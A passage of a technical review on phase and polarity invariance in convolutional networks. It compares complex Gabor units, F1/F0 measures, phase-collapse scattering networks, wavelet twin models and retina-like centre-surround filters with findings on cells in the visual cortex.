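Apart from cos p, the series has no odd terms. Shifting a filter's phase by 180 degrees negates cos p and leaves the other terms unchanged. Adding the responses of two opposite filters therefore cancels cos p, the only term that distinguishes the two polarities, and doubles the rest. The largest remaining variation is cos 2p, which makes the response rise and fall twice per cycle. Adding two more filters, at 90 and 270 degrees, cancels cos 2p as well and leaves cos 4p as the largest variation, with an amplitude 13% of the average response.

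However, rectified Gabor filters don't automatically lead to phase invariance. The paper also proves that if the filters cover the full range of phases, a suitable mix of positive and negative weights can make the combined response arbitrarily narrow, confined to phases near one value and its opposite. The same kind of first layer could therefore support second-layer units that are extremely selective for phase. The complex Gabor units in conv2d1 tolerate changes in phase because of the weights learned in training.

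### What the F1/F0 ratio measures

Neuroscientists usually cannot measure a cell's input weights, so they distinguish simple from complex cells by their responses. In the standard test, they drift a grating across the cell's receptive field. F0 is the cell's mean response over time minus its spontaneous activity, and F1 is the amplitude of the part of the response that rises and falls once per grating cycle. They classify the cell as simple if F1/F0 is above 1 and complex if it is below 1. In their simulations, Lian and colleagues replaced the drifting grating with still gratings at a series of phases, which also works for a network that takes only still images.

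The cosine series gives both quantities. For a single rectified filter, F0 is 1/π and F1 is ½, so the ratio F1/F0 is π/2, or about 1.57. For an opposite pair, F1 is zero, so the ratio is also zero. An ideal complex cell has the same ratio, but the pair's response still swings between zero and its maximum twice per cycle.

For units that add rectified filters without biases, it is possible to say exactly what the ratio detects. Only the cos p term changes when polarity reverses, so F1 is zero exactly when the unit ignores the polarity of gratings. No other variation with phase affects the ratio. If a unit puts weight a on one member of a pair and a smaller weight c on the other, then

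F1/F0 = (π/2) · (a − c) / (a + c).

This equals 1, the border between the two classes, when c is about 0.22a. A unit that responds four times as strongly to one polarity as to the other would still count as complex. Dividing the lowest response at any phase by the highest gives a better indication of phase invariance:

| Unit | F1/F0 | Lowest response ÷ highest |
|---|---|---|
| One rectified filter | 1.57 | 0 |
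| Pair with weights 1 and 0.5 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Pair with equal weights | 0 | 0 |
| Three filters, 120° apart | 0 | 0.87 |
| Four filters, 90° apart | 0 | 0.71 |

Another standard test has the same weakness. *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) describes a stationary grating whose light and dark stripes repeatedly trade places. Complex cells should respond twice per cycle, once for each polarity. *Extraclassical receptive field phenomena & short-range connectivity in V1* measures this by dividing the response at twice the reversal frequency (F2) by the response at the reversal frequency (F1). In its simulation of the primary visual cortex (V1), complex cells mostly score above 1 and simple cells below 1. A single rectified filter scores 0.42, but a pair with opposite polarities has no F1, so it counts as complex. Repeating the test with the grating in different positions would expose the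 pair, because it never responds when the grating is shifted 90 degrees from the position where the pair responds most. Averaging the scores over positions, as the simulation does, can hide this.

### Comparison with visual cortex

The calculated values are close to those from real cells. *Binocular Neurons in Parastriate Cortex* reports recordings from 20 simple and 17 complex cells in area 18 of the cat's visual cortex. The ratios clustered between 1.6 and 2.0 for simple cells and between 0.2 and 0.6 for complex ones. The simple cells averaged 1.67, a little above the 1.57 of a plain rectified filter. A firing threshold could account for the difference. *Pooling strategies in V1 can account for the functional and structural diversity* models a cell's response by subtracting a threshold from a cosine before rectifying, and a threshold of about a fifth of the peak raises the ratio to 1.67.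 Rectifying and squaring without a threshold gives 1.70, so the average alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The complex cells' ratios are clearly above zero. If each cell pooled a single opposite pair, a ratio of 0.2 would mean that the weaker polarity produced 77% of the stronger one's response, and a ratio of 0.6 would mean 45%. Cells that neuroscientists call complex can therefore still substantially prefer one polarity.

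Mata and Ringach (2005), in *Spatial Overlap of ON and OFF Subregions*, tested polarity more directly in macaques. They flashed small bright and dark dots and mapped where each kind made a cell fire more. The two maps coincide for an ideal complex cell and are opposites for an ideal simple cell. Mata and Ringach also measured F1/F0 in 98 of the cells, and the ratio correlated with every measure of overlap between the maps. That fits the calculation above, in which the ratio depends on polarity. However, the paper also cites recordings from awake animals in which the correlation was weak.

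Researchers dispute whether simple and complex cells are separate kinds. The ratio has two peaks across V1, but Mata and Ringach showed that a single population can produce this pattern. In their model, the distance between a cell's bright and dark regions varies continuously around one peak, yet the overlap measures still form two. A firing threshold can also turn one peak into two. In the simulated cells of *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex*, the ratio has two peaks when calculated from firing rates but only one when calculated from membrane potentials, before the threshold. The ReLU is also a threshold, so the division between complex Gabor units and their neighbours in conv2d1 may partly depend on where people chose to draw it.

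Contrast also complicates the comparison. In *Comparison of contrast-dependent phase sensitivity in primary visual cortex*, 114 of 365 complex cells in cats (31%) had a higher F1/F0 ratio at low contrast. In a network without biases, halving the contrast would halve every response and leave the ratio unchanged. But a negative bias could raise a unit's ratio at low contrast if the response to the weaker polarity fell below the threshold before the response to the stronger one. Measuring InceptionV1's units at a single contrast could therefore make them look more or less invariant than they are in general.

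The wiring of conv2d1 resembles Hubel and Wiesel's old proposal about complex cells in the brain. As *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) recounts, they concluded that a complex cell probably receives input from several simple cells with the same preferred orientation and slightly different preferred locations. There is evidence that simple cells directly drive many complex cells, but *Contrastive Topographic Models* also cites a rival theory in which the two types are the same circuit at low and high gain. In conv2d1, by contrast, we know which inputs a unit combines.

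Zhang and colleagues found that a similar sequence of operations predicts real cells well. They fitted small convolutional models to recordings from about 2,100 V1 neurons in two macaques. Each model applied nine filters, a ReLU and max pooling, then took a weighted sum. These models predicted responses to lines, corners, curves and other patterns better than standard Gabor models of simple and complex cells did. The ReLU contributed most to this advantage, which was largest for neurons that preferred complex patterns to plain edges. The result is therefore not evidence about complex cells specifically.

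### Phase tuning in other trained networks

Neuroscientists have also shown gratings to 13 trained networks, including AlexNet, VGG and several residual networks, which have shortcut connections around their layers. They sampled units at random, as if recording with an electrode, and compared the units' F1/F0 ratios with those of macaque cells. At least one of the 736 combinations of network, layer and image scale matched the macaque distribution almost perfectly. InceptionV1 was not among the networks, and a good match could come from units that ignore polarity without ignoring phase.

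Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) measured phase invariance in VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*. A common way to study a unit is to adjust an image until the unit responds as strongly as possible. This can miss the phase invariance of an imperfect complex cell, because the cell usually responds slightly more to one phase than to the others. For a simulated cell whose response stayed above 80% of its maximum at every phase, four of six such searches ended at the same image.

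Cadena and colleagues instead searched for several images at once, rewarding strong responses and a large distance between the two most similar images. They used the smallest distance rather than the average because, for a perfectly phase-invariant cell, the average is largest when half the images have one phase and half have the opposite phase. Those images would show that the cell ignores polarity, but not how it responds to the phases in between.

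All 256 units in VGG-19's layer conv3_1 tolerated considerable variation. The smallest distance between images grew by a factor of 2 to 100 while the average response stayed above 90% of the maximum. Units in a network with the same architecture but random weights were much less tolerant, so training produced most of this invariance.

To isolate phase, Cadena and colleagues then generated a texture twice as wide as a unit's receptive field and adjusted it so that crops from every position excited the unit. They divided the average response to the crops by the average response to the unit's own preferred images. The two averages were similar for a fair number of units, which indicates near-perfect phase invariance. One of these units responds to a grid of dark lines on a lighter background, at any position and orientation. Its tolerance to position doesn't imply tolerance to polarity, because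 shifting thin dark lines never turns them into light ones, whereas shifting a sine-wave grating can swap its dark and light bars.

ResNet-50, a residual network trained on the same photographs, had far fewer phase-invariant units in its corresponding layers. It may still have something like complex Gabor units. Averages of two preferred images excited its units strongly, and Cadena and colleagues show that a detector built from complex cells at fixed places would respond the same way. Such a detector tolerates small shifts of each edge but not a shift of the whole pattern.

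Models can also learn these units without being trained to classify. Dähne, Wilbert and Wiskott (2014), in *Response of the SFA units with respect to phase and orientation*, used slow feature analysis, which learns features whose values change as slowly as possible over time. In one simulation, 45 of 50 units had an F1/F0 ratio below 1. Chuang, Yun and colleagues used natural images to train a model in which each unit has two filters and separates the strength of a pattern from its phase. Many of the learned pairs were Gabor filters about 90 degrees apart in phase, as in the energy model. However, that model's design builds in phase invariance, whereas InceptionV1's architecture doesn't require conv2d1 to combine filters of opposite polarity.

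Olah and colleagues say their evidence that the same features and circuits recur across networks is anecdotal. The weights of complex Gabor units have been examined in detail only in InceptionV1. Testing each unit in conv2d1 with gratings at a full range of phases and several contrasts would establish how many units ignore phase as well as polarity.

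## Networks designed to discard phase

One way to test how useful the phase tolerance of InceptionV1's complex Gabor units is would be to build such tolerance into a network by hand and measure how well the network classifies images. Guth, Zarka and Mallat did this in every layer in *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks* (2021). A second group did it only in the first layer of AlexNet and of ResNet-34, a 34-layer residual network.

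### The complex modulus

Take two striped filters with the same orientation and wavelength, a quarter of a cycle apart in phase, and call their responses a and b. Writing these as one complex number, z = a + ib, turns the two filters into a single complex filter, or complex wavelet. For a matching grating of strength A at phase p, a is A cos p and b is A sin p, so z has length A and angle p. Its modulus,

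|z| = √(a² + b²) = A,

keeps the strength and discards the phase. This is the square root of what the energy model of complex cells computes. Guth and colleagues call the operation phase collapse.

Discarding phase makes sense because a small shift of the image changes little else. If a filter's stripes have a wavelength of 8 pixels, moving the image one pixel across them rotates z by 45 degrees and leaves its length almost the same. Guth and colleagues prove that, for a filter that fades out towards its borders, the error from treating the shift as a pure rotation of z is at most σ|τ| times the overall size of the image, where τ is the shift and σ measures the range of frequencies the filter responds to. Filters with more stripes respond to a narrower range, so the approximation holds for larger shifts.

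An ordinary network can approximate |z| by adding the outputs of four rectified filters whose phases are a quarter cycle apart. Their sum, |a| + |b|, stays within a factor of √2 of |z|. Guth and colleagues cite the paired filters in AlexNet's first layer as a sign that real networks may do this, though the sum requires two opposite-polarity pairs rather than one.

### A network built from fixed wavelets

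Each layer of their network has three steps. A learned 1×1 layer P mixes the channels at each position. A fixed set of filters W then processes each mixed channel, using one blurring filter and several oriented complex wavelets (eight for ImageNet, four for CIFAR-10). Finally, the modulus removes the phase:

xⱼ₊₁ = |W Pⱼ xⱼ|.

The network has no biases, and training adjusts only the channel mixing and the final linear classifier, not the spatial filters. Guth and colleagues call this a learned scattering network, after the scattering transform, an older design that repeats the wavelets and the modulus without learned mixing. In a second version, a skip connection passes on both |WPx| and WPx, so the next layer can still use the phase.

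| Network | CIFAR-10 error (%) | ImageNet top-1 error (%) | ImageNet parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering transform | 27.7 | 73.0 | |
| Learned scattering | 11.7 | 35.9 | 36.0 |
| Learned scattering with skip connection | 7.7 | 30.1 | 62.8 |
| ResNet | 8.8 | 30.2 | 11.7 |

The ResNet used for comparison is ResNet-18 on ImageNet and the much smaller ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The version with skip connections needs only 12 layers to match ResNet-18, but it has more than five times as many parameters. On CIFAR-10 it has 83.1 million parameters, compared with 0.27 million for ResNet-20. The fixed wavelets multiply the number of channels, so each mixing step needs many more weights.

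Strictly, the network has two nonlinearities, although Guth and colleagues describe the modulus as the only one. The other rescales the responses at each position, after each mixing step, so that their combined size is one. This leaves the phase unchanged, so it doesn't affect the comparison with other treatments of phase.

### Shrinking amplitude instead of removing phase

Many researchers had explained the ReLU differently, as a threshold that removes weak responses and leaves a few strong ones. A ReLU with threshold b does both jobs at once, as this decomposition of its output for a real response r shows:

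max(0, r − b) = ½ max(0, |r| − b) + ½ sign(r) max(0, |r| − b).

The first term does not depend on the sign of r. The second, known as soft-thresholding, keeps the sign and reduces the magnitude. The complex version shortens z by b without changing its angle, or sets z to zero if it is shorter than b.

Replacing the modulus with soft-thresholding raised the learned scattering network's error on CIFAR-10 from 11.7% to 36.7% without skip connections and from 7.7% to 22.5% with them. Three other functions that change amplitude but keep phase gave errors of 38.5% to 40.7% without skip connections and 17.0% to 19.5% with them. Without skip connections, all four functions gave higher error than the scattering transform, which has no learned parameters before its classifier.

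Suppose that two textures differ only in the strength of their stripes, 3 in one and 1 in the other, and that the stripes can fall anywhere. The signed responses, 3 cos p and cos p, both average zero over all phases p, so a linear classifier can't separate the textures by comparing their average responses. Soft-thresholding the complex response z with b = 0.5 shrinks its length to 2.5 for one texture and 0.5 for the other, but its angle is still random, so both averages stay at zero. Taking the modulus of z gives averages of 3 and 1, which separate the textures. A plain ReLU also separates them, because its average response is proportional to the strength of the stripes.

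Guth and colleagues also argue that repeating a threshold adds little. Thresholding works best on sparse responses, where most of the total is in a few large values. They prove that making responses sparser raises a lower bound on the randomness of their phases. Once the phases are completely random and independent of the amplitudes, no further length-preserving change of coordinates can make the responses much sparser. Their numerical estimates suggest that such a change could reduce the sum of the amplitudes by only about 11%. Removing the phases between thresholds avoids this limit. The paper analyses idealised cases and offers them as a qualitative explanation.

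### In what sense phase removal is sufficient and necessary

Guth and colleagues describe phase collapse as both sufficient and necessary for high accuracy. They call it sufficient because a network can match a ResNet when the modulus replaces the ReLU. But the version that always discards phase falls almost six percentage points short of ResNet-18 on ImageNet, and the version that matches it can keep or discard phase at each layer. They explain that photographs are only locally translation-invariant. The sky is usually at the top and the subject near the centre, so phase at larger scales carries useful information about where things are.

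In slides on the paper, Guth and colleagues argue that phase collapse must be necessary because nonlinearities that preserve phase perform badly. This conclusion goes further than the experiments, which tested four such functions. It also leaves out functions that alter phase without removing it, such as the ReLU. On a conference poster, they say more carefully that it is "necessary for the non-linearity to act on the phase".

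They also checked this in a ResNet-18 with ordinary learned filters and no biases, where the only phase to remove is the sign:

| Nonlinearity | What happens to the sign | ImageNet top-1 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | negative responses become zero | 32.6 |
| Absolute value | removed | 35.3 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | kept | 44.6 |
| Soft-sign, r/(1 + \|r\|) | kept | 49.3 |
| Soft-thresholding | kept | 50.0 |

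The large gap was between functions that keep the sign and functions that don't. Removing the sign completely was somewhat worse than using the ReLU.

### Max pooling as an approximate modulus

AlexNet and ResNet do not compute a modulus, but the max pooling after their first layer can have nearly the same effect. *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps* (Leterme, Polisano and colleagues, 2022) works out when this happens. Adding a bias and applying a ReLU never changes which response in a neighbourhood is largest, so the paper studies the maximum of the raw responses. Over a small neighbourhood, a Gabor filter's response is roughly |z| cos p, where |z| hardly changes and p advances steadily from one position to the next. If cos p is close to 1 somewhere in the neighbourhood, the maximum is close to |z|.

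The pooling window must therefore be at least about one wavelength wide, so that it contains a peak whatever the phase, but small compared with the distance over which |z| changes. The second condition requires a filter tuned to a narrow range of frequencies. The theorem on shift invariance allows a range of at most π/m, where m is the number of pixels between neighbouring filter positions. This limit is an eighth of the full range of 2π for AlexNet (m = 4) and a quarter for ResNet (m = 2).

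A further difficulty is that the network computes responses only at every m-th pixel, so it can miss the peak. AlexNet takes the maximum over a 3×3 grid of positions four pixels apart. How close the maximum comes to |z| depends on which phases the grid samples, and therefore on the wavelength and orientation of the stripes. The paper's formula for the expected error gives these values for four example filters:

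| Stripes in the filter | Phases the grid samples | Lowest possible maximum ÷ modulus | Expected squared error ÷ squared modulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical, wavelength 4 pixels | 1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Vertical, wavelength 8 pixels | 2, 180° apart | 0 | 0.23 |
| Vertical, wavelength 12 pixels | 3, 120° apart | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Tilted by 18°, wavelength 11.4 pixels | 9, 40° apart | 0.94 | below 0.001 |

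At a wavelength of 4 pixels, every position has the same phase, so pooling adds no invariance. At 8 pixels, the maximum is |a|, the same as an opposite-polarity pair would give. Tilting the stripes helps because the three rows of the grid then also differ in phase.

Pooling can therefore make a single filter's response almost invariant to polarity. Reversing the polarity shifts p by 180 degrees, which barely changes the maximum because it stays close to |z|. This invariance needs extra filters, which pooling supplies as copies of the same filter at neighbouring positions. This method works only for filters with several stripes. Around a light-to-dark step, the two-weight filter [−1, 1] outputs only 0 and −1, so the maximum is 0 however large the window.

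The argument depends on an unproved conjecture about the size of the approximation error, and it assumes that all phases are equally likely and that phase is independent of amplitude. Trained filters meet the frequency condition only roughly. Leterme and colleagues count 26 Gabor-like filters among the 64 in the first layer of the version of AlexNet they use, which has fewer first-layer filters than the original's 96. On average, 67% of the energy of these 26 filters lies within the permitted frequency range, compared with 76% for the 22 Gabor-like filters in ResNet-34.

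Leterme and colleagues tested their predictions on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, using fixed wavelets in place of trained filters. The maximum differed most from the modulus at the frequencies the formula predicts. The pooled responses also changed most at these frequencies when the photograph moved one pixel sideways, except for filters with horizontal stripes, which such a shift barely affects. The modulus was nearly stable at every frequency, although the theorem guarantees only that a one-pixel shift changes it by at most 39% for a filter with a frequency range of π/4.

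### The wavelet twin models

*From CNNs to Shift-Invariant Twin Models Based on Complex Wavelets* (Leterme, Polisano and colleagues, 2022) tests the modulus in trained networks. Each network's "twin" restricts some first-layer filters (32 of 64 in AlexNet, 24 of 64 in ResNet-34) to greyscale wavelets from a fixed set and leaves the rest free. Training still determines which wavelet each restricted channel uses and how it mixes the three colours into grey. In the first version of the twin, the restricted filters are real-valued and followed by the usual max pooling. The second version adds each wavelet's quarter-cycle partner and, in the restricted channels, replaces max pooling with the modulus, followed by a bias and a ReLU.

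To measure stability, Leterme and colleagues shifted each test image by one to eight pixels and counted how often the network's top prediction changed. They scaled this flip rate so that ordinary AlexNet scores 100.

| First layer | AlexNet top-1 error (%) | AlexNet flip rate | ResNet-34 top-1 error (%) | ResNet-34 flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All filters learned | 45.3 | 100.0 | 27.6 | 78.1 |
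| Some real wavelets, max pooling | 44.9 | 101.4 | 27.4 | 77.2 |
| Some complex wavelets, modulus | 44.3 | 88.0 | 27.2 | 73.1 |

Replacing half of AlexNet's learned filters with ready-made wavelets did not reduce its accuracy. Using the modulus instead of max pooling then made both networks more stable and slightly more accurate. The accuracy gain was larger for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, where the error fell from 14.5% to 12.9%. A wavelet and its negative have the same modulus, so the wavelet channels can't distinguish the two polarities, and the networks did well without that information. But the 32 or 40 filters that are still learned can supply it, so the result doesn't show that a network can do without polarity altogether.

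More stability doesn't always bring more accuracy. A simpler remedy for unstable pooling is to blur the responses before discarding some positions. In the AlexNet twin, blurring everywhere gave a flip rate of 63.1 and an error of 44.3%. Using the modulus instead of blurring in the wavelet channels raised the flip rate to 69.4 but cut the error to 43.3%. Leterme and colleagues attribute the lower error to fine detail that blurring removes and the modulus keeps. In ResNet-34, the modulus had no accuracy advantage over a form of blurring that adapts to the image (26.1% against 26.0% error), although it needs less computation.

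### Why an absolute value helps less

The success of the modulus seems to conflict with the results of Shang and colleagues, who found that replacing the ReLU with an absolute value helped little in early layers and did harm in deeper ones. The results differ partly because the modulus removes the dependence on phase, while the absolute value of one real filter's response removes only the sign and so still depends on phase, as does the sum of an opposite-polarity pair.

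This explanation fits the mathematics, but none of these experiments tests it directly by comparing two networks that differ only in whether they output |a| or |z|. Guth and colleagues tried the absolute value and the modulus in different architectures, and the twin models compare the modulus with max pooling. A network with absolute values could also learn both filters and add |a| and |b| in the next layer, which would recover much of the invariance.

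The ImageNet results suggest that passing z to the next layer matters at least as much as discarding its phase. The learned scattering network without skip connections had an error of 35.9%, and the bias-free ResNet-18 with absolute values had 35.3%. The two networks differ in many ways, but discarding the whole phase gave no visible advantage over discarding the sign. The learned scattering network matched the standard ResNet-18 only when skip connections also passed z to the next layer.

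Shang and colleagues' CReLU likewise lets the next layer use a real-valued response with or without its sign. In both studies, the most accurate design offered both options. Those designs also had more parameters, but that can't fully explain their higher accuracy, since the half-size CReLU network also beat the larger absolute-value network.

### Sign and phase in deeper layers

More recent work seems at first to point the other way. In *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, Yıldırım (2026) stopped a trained network partway through processing pairs of images from different classes, combined the sizes of one image's responses with the signs of the other's, and let the network finish. Swapping the signs after a ReLU in ResNet-50 had almost no effect, because no response is negative there. Just before the ReLU in late blocks, the prediction followed the image that supplied the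 signs in up to 88% of cases, compared with 1% by chance.

These signs determine which late units the ReLU leaves active. They are different from the polarity of an edge under an early filter, and the set of active late units can identify a class regardless of how the first layers treat polarity. Yıldırım also swapped the Fourier phase of whole response maps, which largely encodes where in the image each feature occurs. Near the second block, the prediction followed the swapped phase in about 70% of cases, and the effect faded in later blocks. Just before the final averaging step, swapping only the mean of each map transferred the class in 93% of cases. ResNet-50 thus relies on spatial arrangement early on and has converted it into position-free averages by the end, much as the learned scattering network does by design.

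## Rotation-symmetric filters in networks with a retina-like first stage

Complex Gabor units tolerate changes in polarity and phase, but each still prefers one orientation, as do most filters in ordinary first layers. A single filter can respond equally to all orientations only if its weights are isotropic, meaning unchanged by any rotation. Cohen and Welling showed that when an image is rotated, the filter must generally be rotated too to produce a rotated copy of the original response map. Rotating an isotropic filter doesn't change it, so its response map rotates with the image. One channel is then equivariant to rotation without rotated copies of the filter, although on a grid of square pixels this is exact only for quarter turns.

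The usual example is the Laplacian of Gaussian. If r is the distance from the filter's centre and σ its width, the weight is

w(r) = (1/πσ⁴) (1 − r²/2σ²) exp(−r²/2σ²).

The weights are positive in the middle, cross zero at a distance of about 1.41σ and are negative in the ring beyond. They sum to zero, so a uniform area produces no response. A difference of Gaussians, which subtracts a broad Gaussian from a narrow one, has nearly the same shape. Both filters are standard models of centre-surround cells in the retina and in the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), which relays the retina's signals to the visual cortex. ON cells respond best to a light centre and OFF cells to a dark one.

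### A single filter before the first layer

In *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021) put a layer with one 11×11 filter in front of an otherwise ordinary network. The next layer has 64 filters of 7×7 pixels and receives only the rectified, normalised output of that one filter. Nine more convolutional layers and three fully connected ones follow. The data were greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, 40,000 for training and 10,000 each for validation and testing.

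The single filter became roughly radially symmetric, with its largest weight at the centre. Its correlation with the best-fitting Laplacian of Gaussian was 0.937, so the fitted shape doesn't account for about 12% of the variance in the weights (1 − 0.937² ≈ 0.12). The fit tests symmetry indirectly, because the large weights near the centre dominate it. Correlating the filter with rotated copies of itself would be more direct. Bertoni and colleagues report comparable behaviour in networks with other numbers of layers and features, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the exact design.

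Most of the 64 filters in the next layer came to resemble Gabor filters. The 48 that fitted best had an average correlation of 0.926 with a Gabor function, and their orientations were fairly evenly spread. Some of the others had more complex shapes. When Bertoni and colleagues trained the same network without the retina-like stage, its first layer mixed Gabor filters with unoriented blobs. The network thus learned some unoriented filters either way, and the retina-like stage separated them from the oriented ones.

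They then added lateral connections, through which the units of the 64-filter layer influence one another across distances of up to six pixels. If h is the layer's output after the ReLU and K the learned connection weights, the new output is

½ (h + K ∗ h),

where ∗ stands for convolution. K has 13×13×64×64 weights, or about 692,000. Bertoni and colleagues trained it with all other weights frozen, so the connections had to adapt to Gabor filters that were already there.

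To analyse K, the paper assigns each filter the orientation of its Gabor fit and finds which orientations a chosen filter connects to most strongly at each displacement. An even filter at 138 degrees connects most strongly to its own orientation nearby, and the preferred orientation turns gradually with distance. Curves drawn through these orientations are close to circular arcs and resemble the "association fields" that psychologists use to describe how people join separate edge fragments into a smooth contour. Earlier work had derived similar curves from how often edges of different orientations occur together in photographs, so the network may have learned which edges tend to continue each other. However, the paper shows the curves for only one filter. Adding the lateral connections raised accuracy, but the extra weights alone might explain the gain.

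### Narrowing the network to imitate the optic nerve

Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, varied the number of channels instead of fixing it at one. Their model retina has two convolutional layers, the first with 32 channels and the second, whose output represents the optic nerve, with 32, 4, 2 or 1. The model cortex has zero to four convolutional layers of 32 channels, followed by two fully connected layers. All the filters are 9×9. Lindsey and colleagues trained ten networks of each design, again on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs.

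A unit in the second layer receives the first layer's output rather than the image itself, so its weights alone don't show what it detects in the image. Lindsey and colleagues therefore started from a blank image and calculated how much a slight change in each pixel would change the unit's response. With 32 channels at the retinal output, the resulting receptive fields were mostly oriented. With 4, 2 or 1 channels, the fields had a centre and a surround, and oriented fields appeared one layer later, where the network widens to 32 channels again.

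To put a number on this, they showed each receptive field bars of every width, orientation and position. They divided the strongest response at the preferred orientation by the strongest response at right angles to it. An isotropic field scores 1. These are the averages for networks with one retinal channel and two convolutional layers in the cortex:

| Receptive fields | Ratio (with 95% confidence interval) |
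|---|---|
| Retinal output | 1.56 ± 0.22 |
| First cortical layer | 3.05 ± 0.30 |
| Second cortical layer | 2.57 ± 0.27 |
| Random noise, for comparison | 1.97 ± 0.08 |

The retinal fields are less oriented than random noise but clearly not perfectly isotropic.

Several controls support the idea that the bottleneck produces centre-surround fields. Adding a second narrow layer, to represent the LGN, gave centre-surround fields in both narrow layers and oriented ones only after the network widened. Normalising each response by its neighbours' activity, as real visual neurons do, left the pattern unchanged. In another control, every retinal unit had its own weights, so the bottleneck limited the number of units but not the number of types. Centre-surround fields still appeared, and the units fell into two clusters, ON and OFF. Lindsey and colleagues also tested an older explanation for centre-surround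 fields, noisy input combined with a penalty on activity. Under these conditions but without a bottleneck, the fields in their network stayed oriented.

The bottleneck alone is not enough, however. When no convolutional layer followed it, the shapes of the retinal fields varied from run to run and were hard to interpret.

Oriented units in the first cortical layer typically combined centre-surround responses lined up along the preferred edge, which is how Hubel and Wiesel thought simple cells might arise. InceptionV1 also has centre-surround units built from oriented ones. For most units in the first cortical layer, searches for the preferred pattern gave much the same result whichever random image they started from, as they would for simple cells. In the second cortical layer, the result usually depended on the starting image, as it would for complex cells.

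### Why a shortage of channels favours an isotropic filter

An oriented filter discards information that later layers cannot restore. For instance, a network whose only channel was the filter [−1, 1] could never detect horizontal edges. A 3×3 filter with 4 at the centre, −1 at the four nearest neighbours and 0 in the corners detects both vertical and horizontal edges. At a step between 0 and 1 in either orientation, it gives 1 on the light side and −1 on the dark side.

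A filter multiplies each sine wave in the image by a gain that depends on the wave's frequency and orientation. A Gabor filter's gain is close to zero for most orientations. In a layer with 32 channels, other filters can cover the orientations that one filter misses. The only filter in a single-channel layer has to pass all of them, and if they matter about equally, the simplest solution is a gain that depends on frequency alone, as in an isotropic filter. The network loses little by leaving orientation until later, because a later, wider layer can build an edge detector by adding a row of centre-surround responses and subtracting the row beside it.

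This accounts for the missing orientation but not for the surround, since a filter that copies one pixel is also isotropic and loses nothing. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the surround to whitening. Low frequencies dominate the second-order statistics of photographs, and a surround weakens them so that different frequencies reach the next layer at more similar strengths. They replaced a one-channel retina with its best linear approximation and retrained the cortex. The first cortical layer then separated the ten classes much better than the first layer of a network without a bottleneck. Linear filtering is therefore useful here, and whitening is a plausible reason. But the units in that cortical layer also receive input from a larger part of the image than the 9×9 patch covered by the comparison units, which could account for some of the advantage.

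Counting channels also doesn't strictly require isotropic filters when there are four of them. Lindeberg and colleagues point out that the rate of change in any direction φ is a weighted sum of the horizontal and vertical rates:

∂φ = cos φ ∂x + sin φ ∂y.

Two edge filters at right angles, each with an opposite-polarity partner to preserve the negative responses that the ReLU sets to zero, would cover every orientation with four channels. The four-channel networks still developed centre-surround fields, possibly because an ON and an OFF filter need only two channels.

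With one channel and the deepest cortex, a linear model explained about 90% of the variance in the retinal output, so the ReLU seems to have removed little. Cutting off half the responses would have lost a great deal, because one channel has no room for separate ON and OFF units. Responses became less linear as Lindsey and colleagues added channels, as one would expect if the extra channels allow ON and OFF units to each encode one polarity.

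Separately, adding cortical layers made the retinal output more linear. A linear decoder could then reconstruct the image from that output more accurately, but the object classes became harder to separate. When few layers follow, the retina has to begin extracting features itself. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that animals differ in the same way. Midget cells, which are roughly linear, make up half of a primate's ganglion cells (the retina's output neurons). The most common type in the mouse, at 13% of ganglion cells, seems to detect predators overhead. But primates also have nonlinear types, and Lindsey and colleagues say that a firm comparison would need recordings from complete populations of cells in several species.

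### One filter per channel

An ordinary convolutional layer with N input and M output channels has N × M spatial filters, one for each pair of input and output channels. In depthwise-separable networks such as ConvNeXt, a depthwise layer has only N, one per input channel.

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, collected more than a million trained depthwise filters in each of two sizes, 5×5 and 7×7. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to describe each filter by a single number. Sweeping this number through its range produced ten common shapes for the 7×7 filters. These include centre-surround shapes, crosses, and first and second derivatives of a difference of Gaussians. A filter counted as classified if its cosine with one of the reconstructed shapes was above 0.7:

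| Network | Filters classified (%) |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 97.3 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 95.2 |
| HorNet Tiny | 80.7 |
| MogaNet Small | 78.9 |
| ConvMixer | 56.6 |

These families are loose, because at a cosine of 0.7 the shape accounts for only half of the filter's variance. In ConvNeXt V2, centre-surround filters were the most common type and dominated the early layers, while crosses dominated the last. A cross looks the same after a quarter turn but not after an eighth, so it has the symmetry of the pixel grid rather than that of a circle.

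ON-centre and OFF-centre filters were both common, so ConvNeXt's weights contain both polarities, which the search for eight filters couldn't show. This doesn't mean they work as pairs, since each filter is applied to a different channel.

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025), in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, later showed that networks perform well with frozen depthwise filters taken from models trained on other data sets. The claim about the eight filters is the newest and narrowest version of this idea. To find them, Babaiee and colleagues generated 50 candidates with an autoencoder and repeatedly removed the one whose loss least reduced the accuracy of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. Accuracy held up until about eight were left. They then searched among close variants of the best ten to choose the final set.

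The original network has 6,624 depthwise filters and an ImageNet accuracy of about 83%. Replacing each of them with a rescaled and shifted copy of the closest of eight shapes gives these accuracies:

| Eight shapes used | No retraining (%) | Filters frozen, rest trained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the search | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Idealised mathematical versions | 65.7 | 82.5 |
| Random | 0.1 | – |

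The first column is good evidence that the trained filters are close to these shapes. The second column is harder to interpret without a result for random shapes, because a network can adapt to the filters it is trained with.

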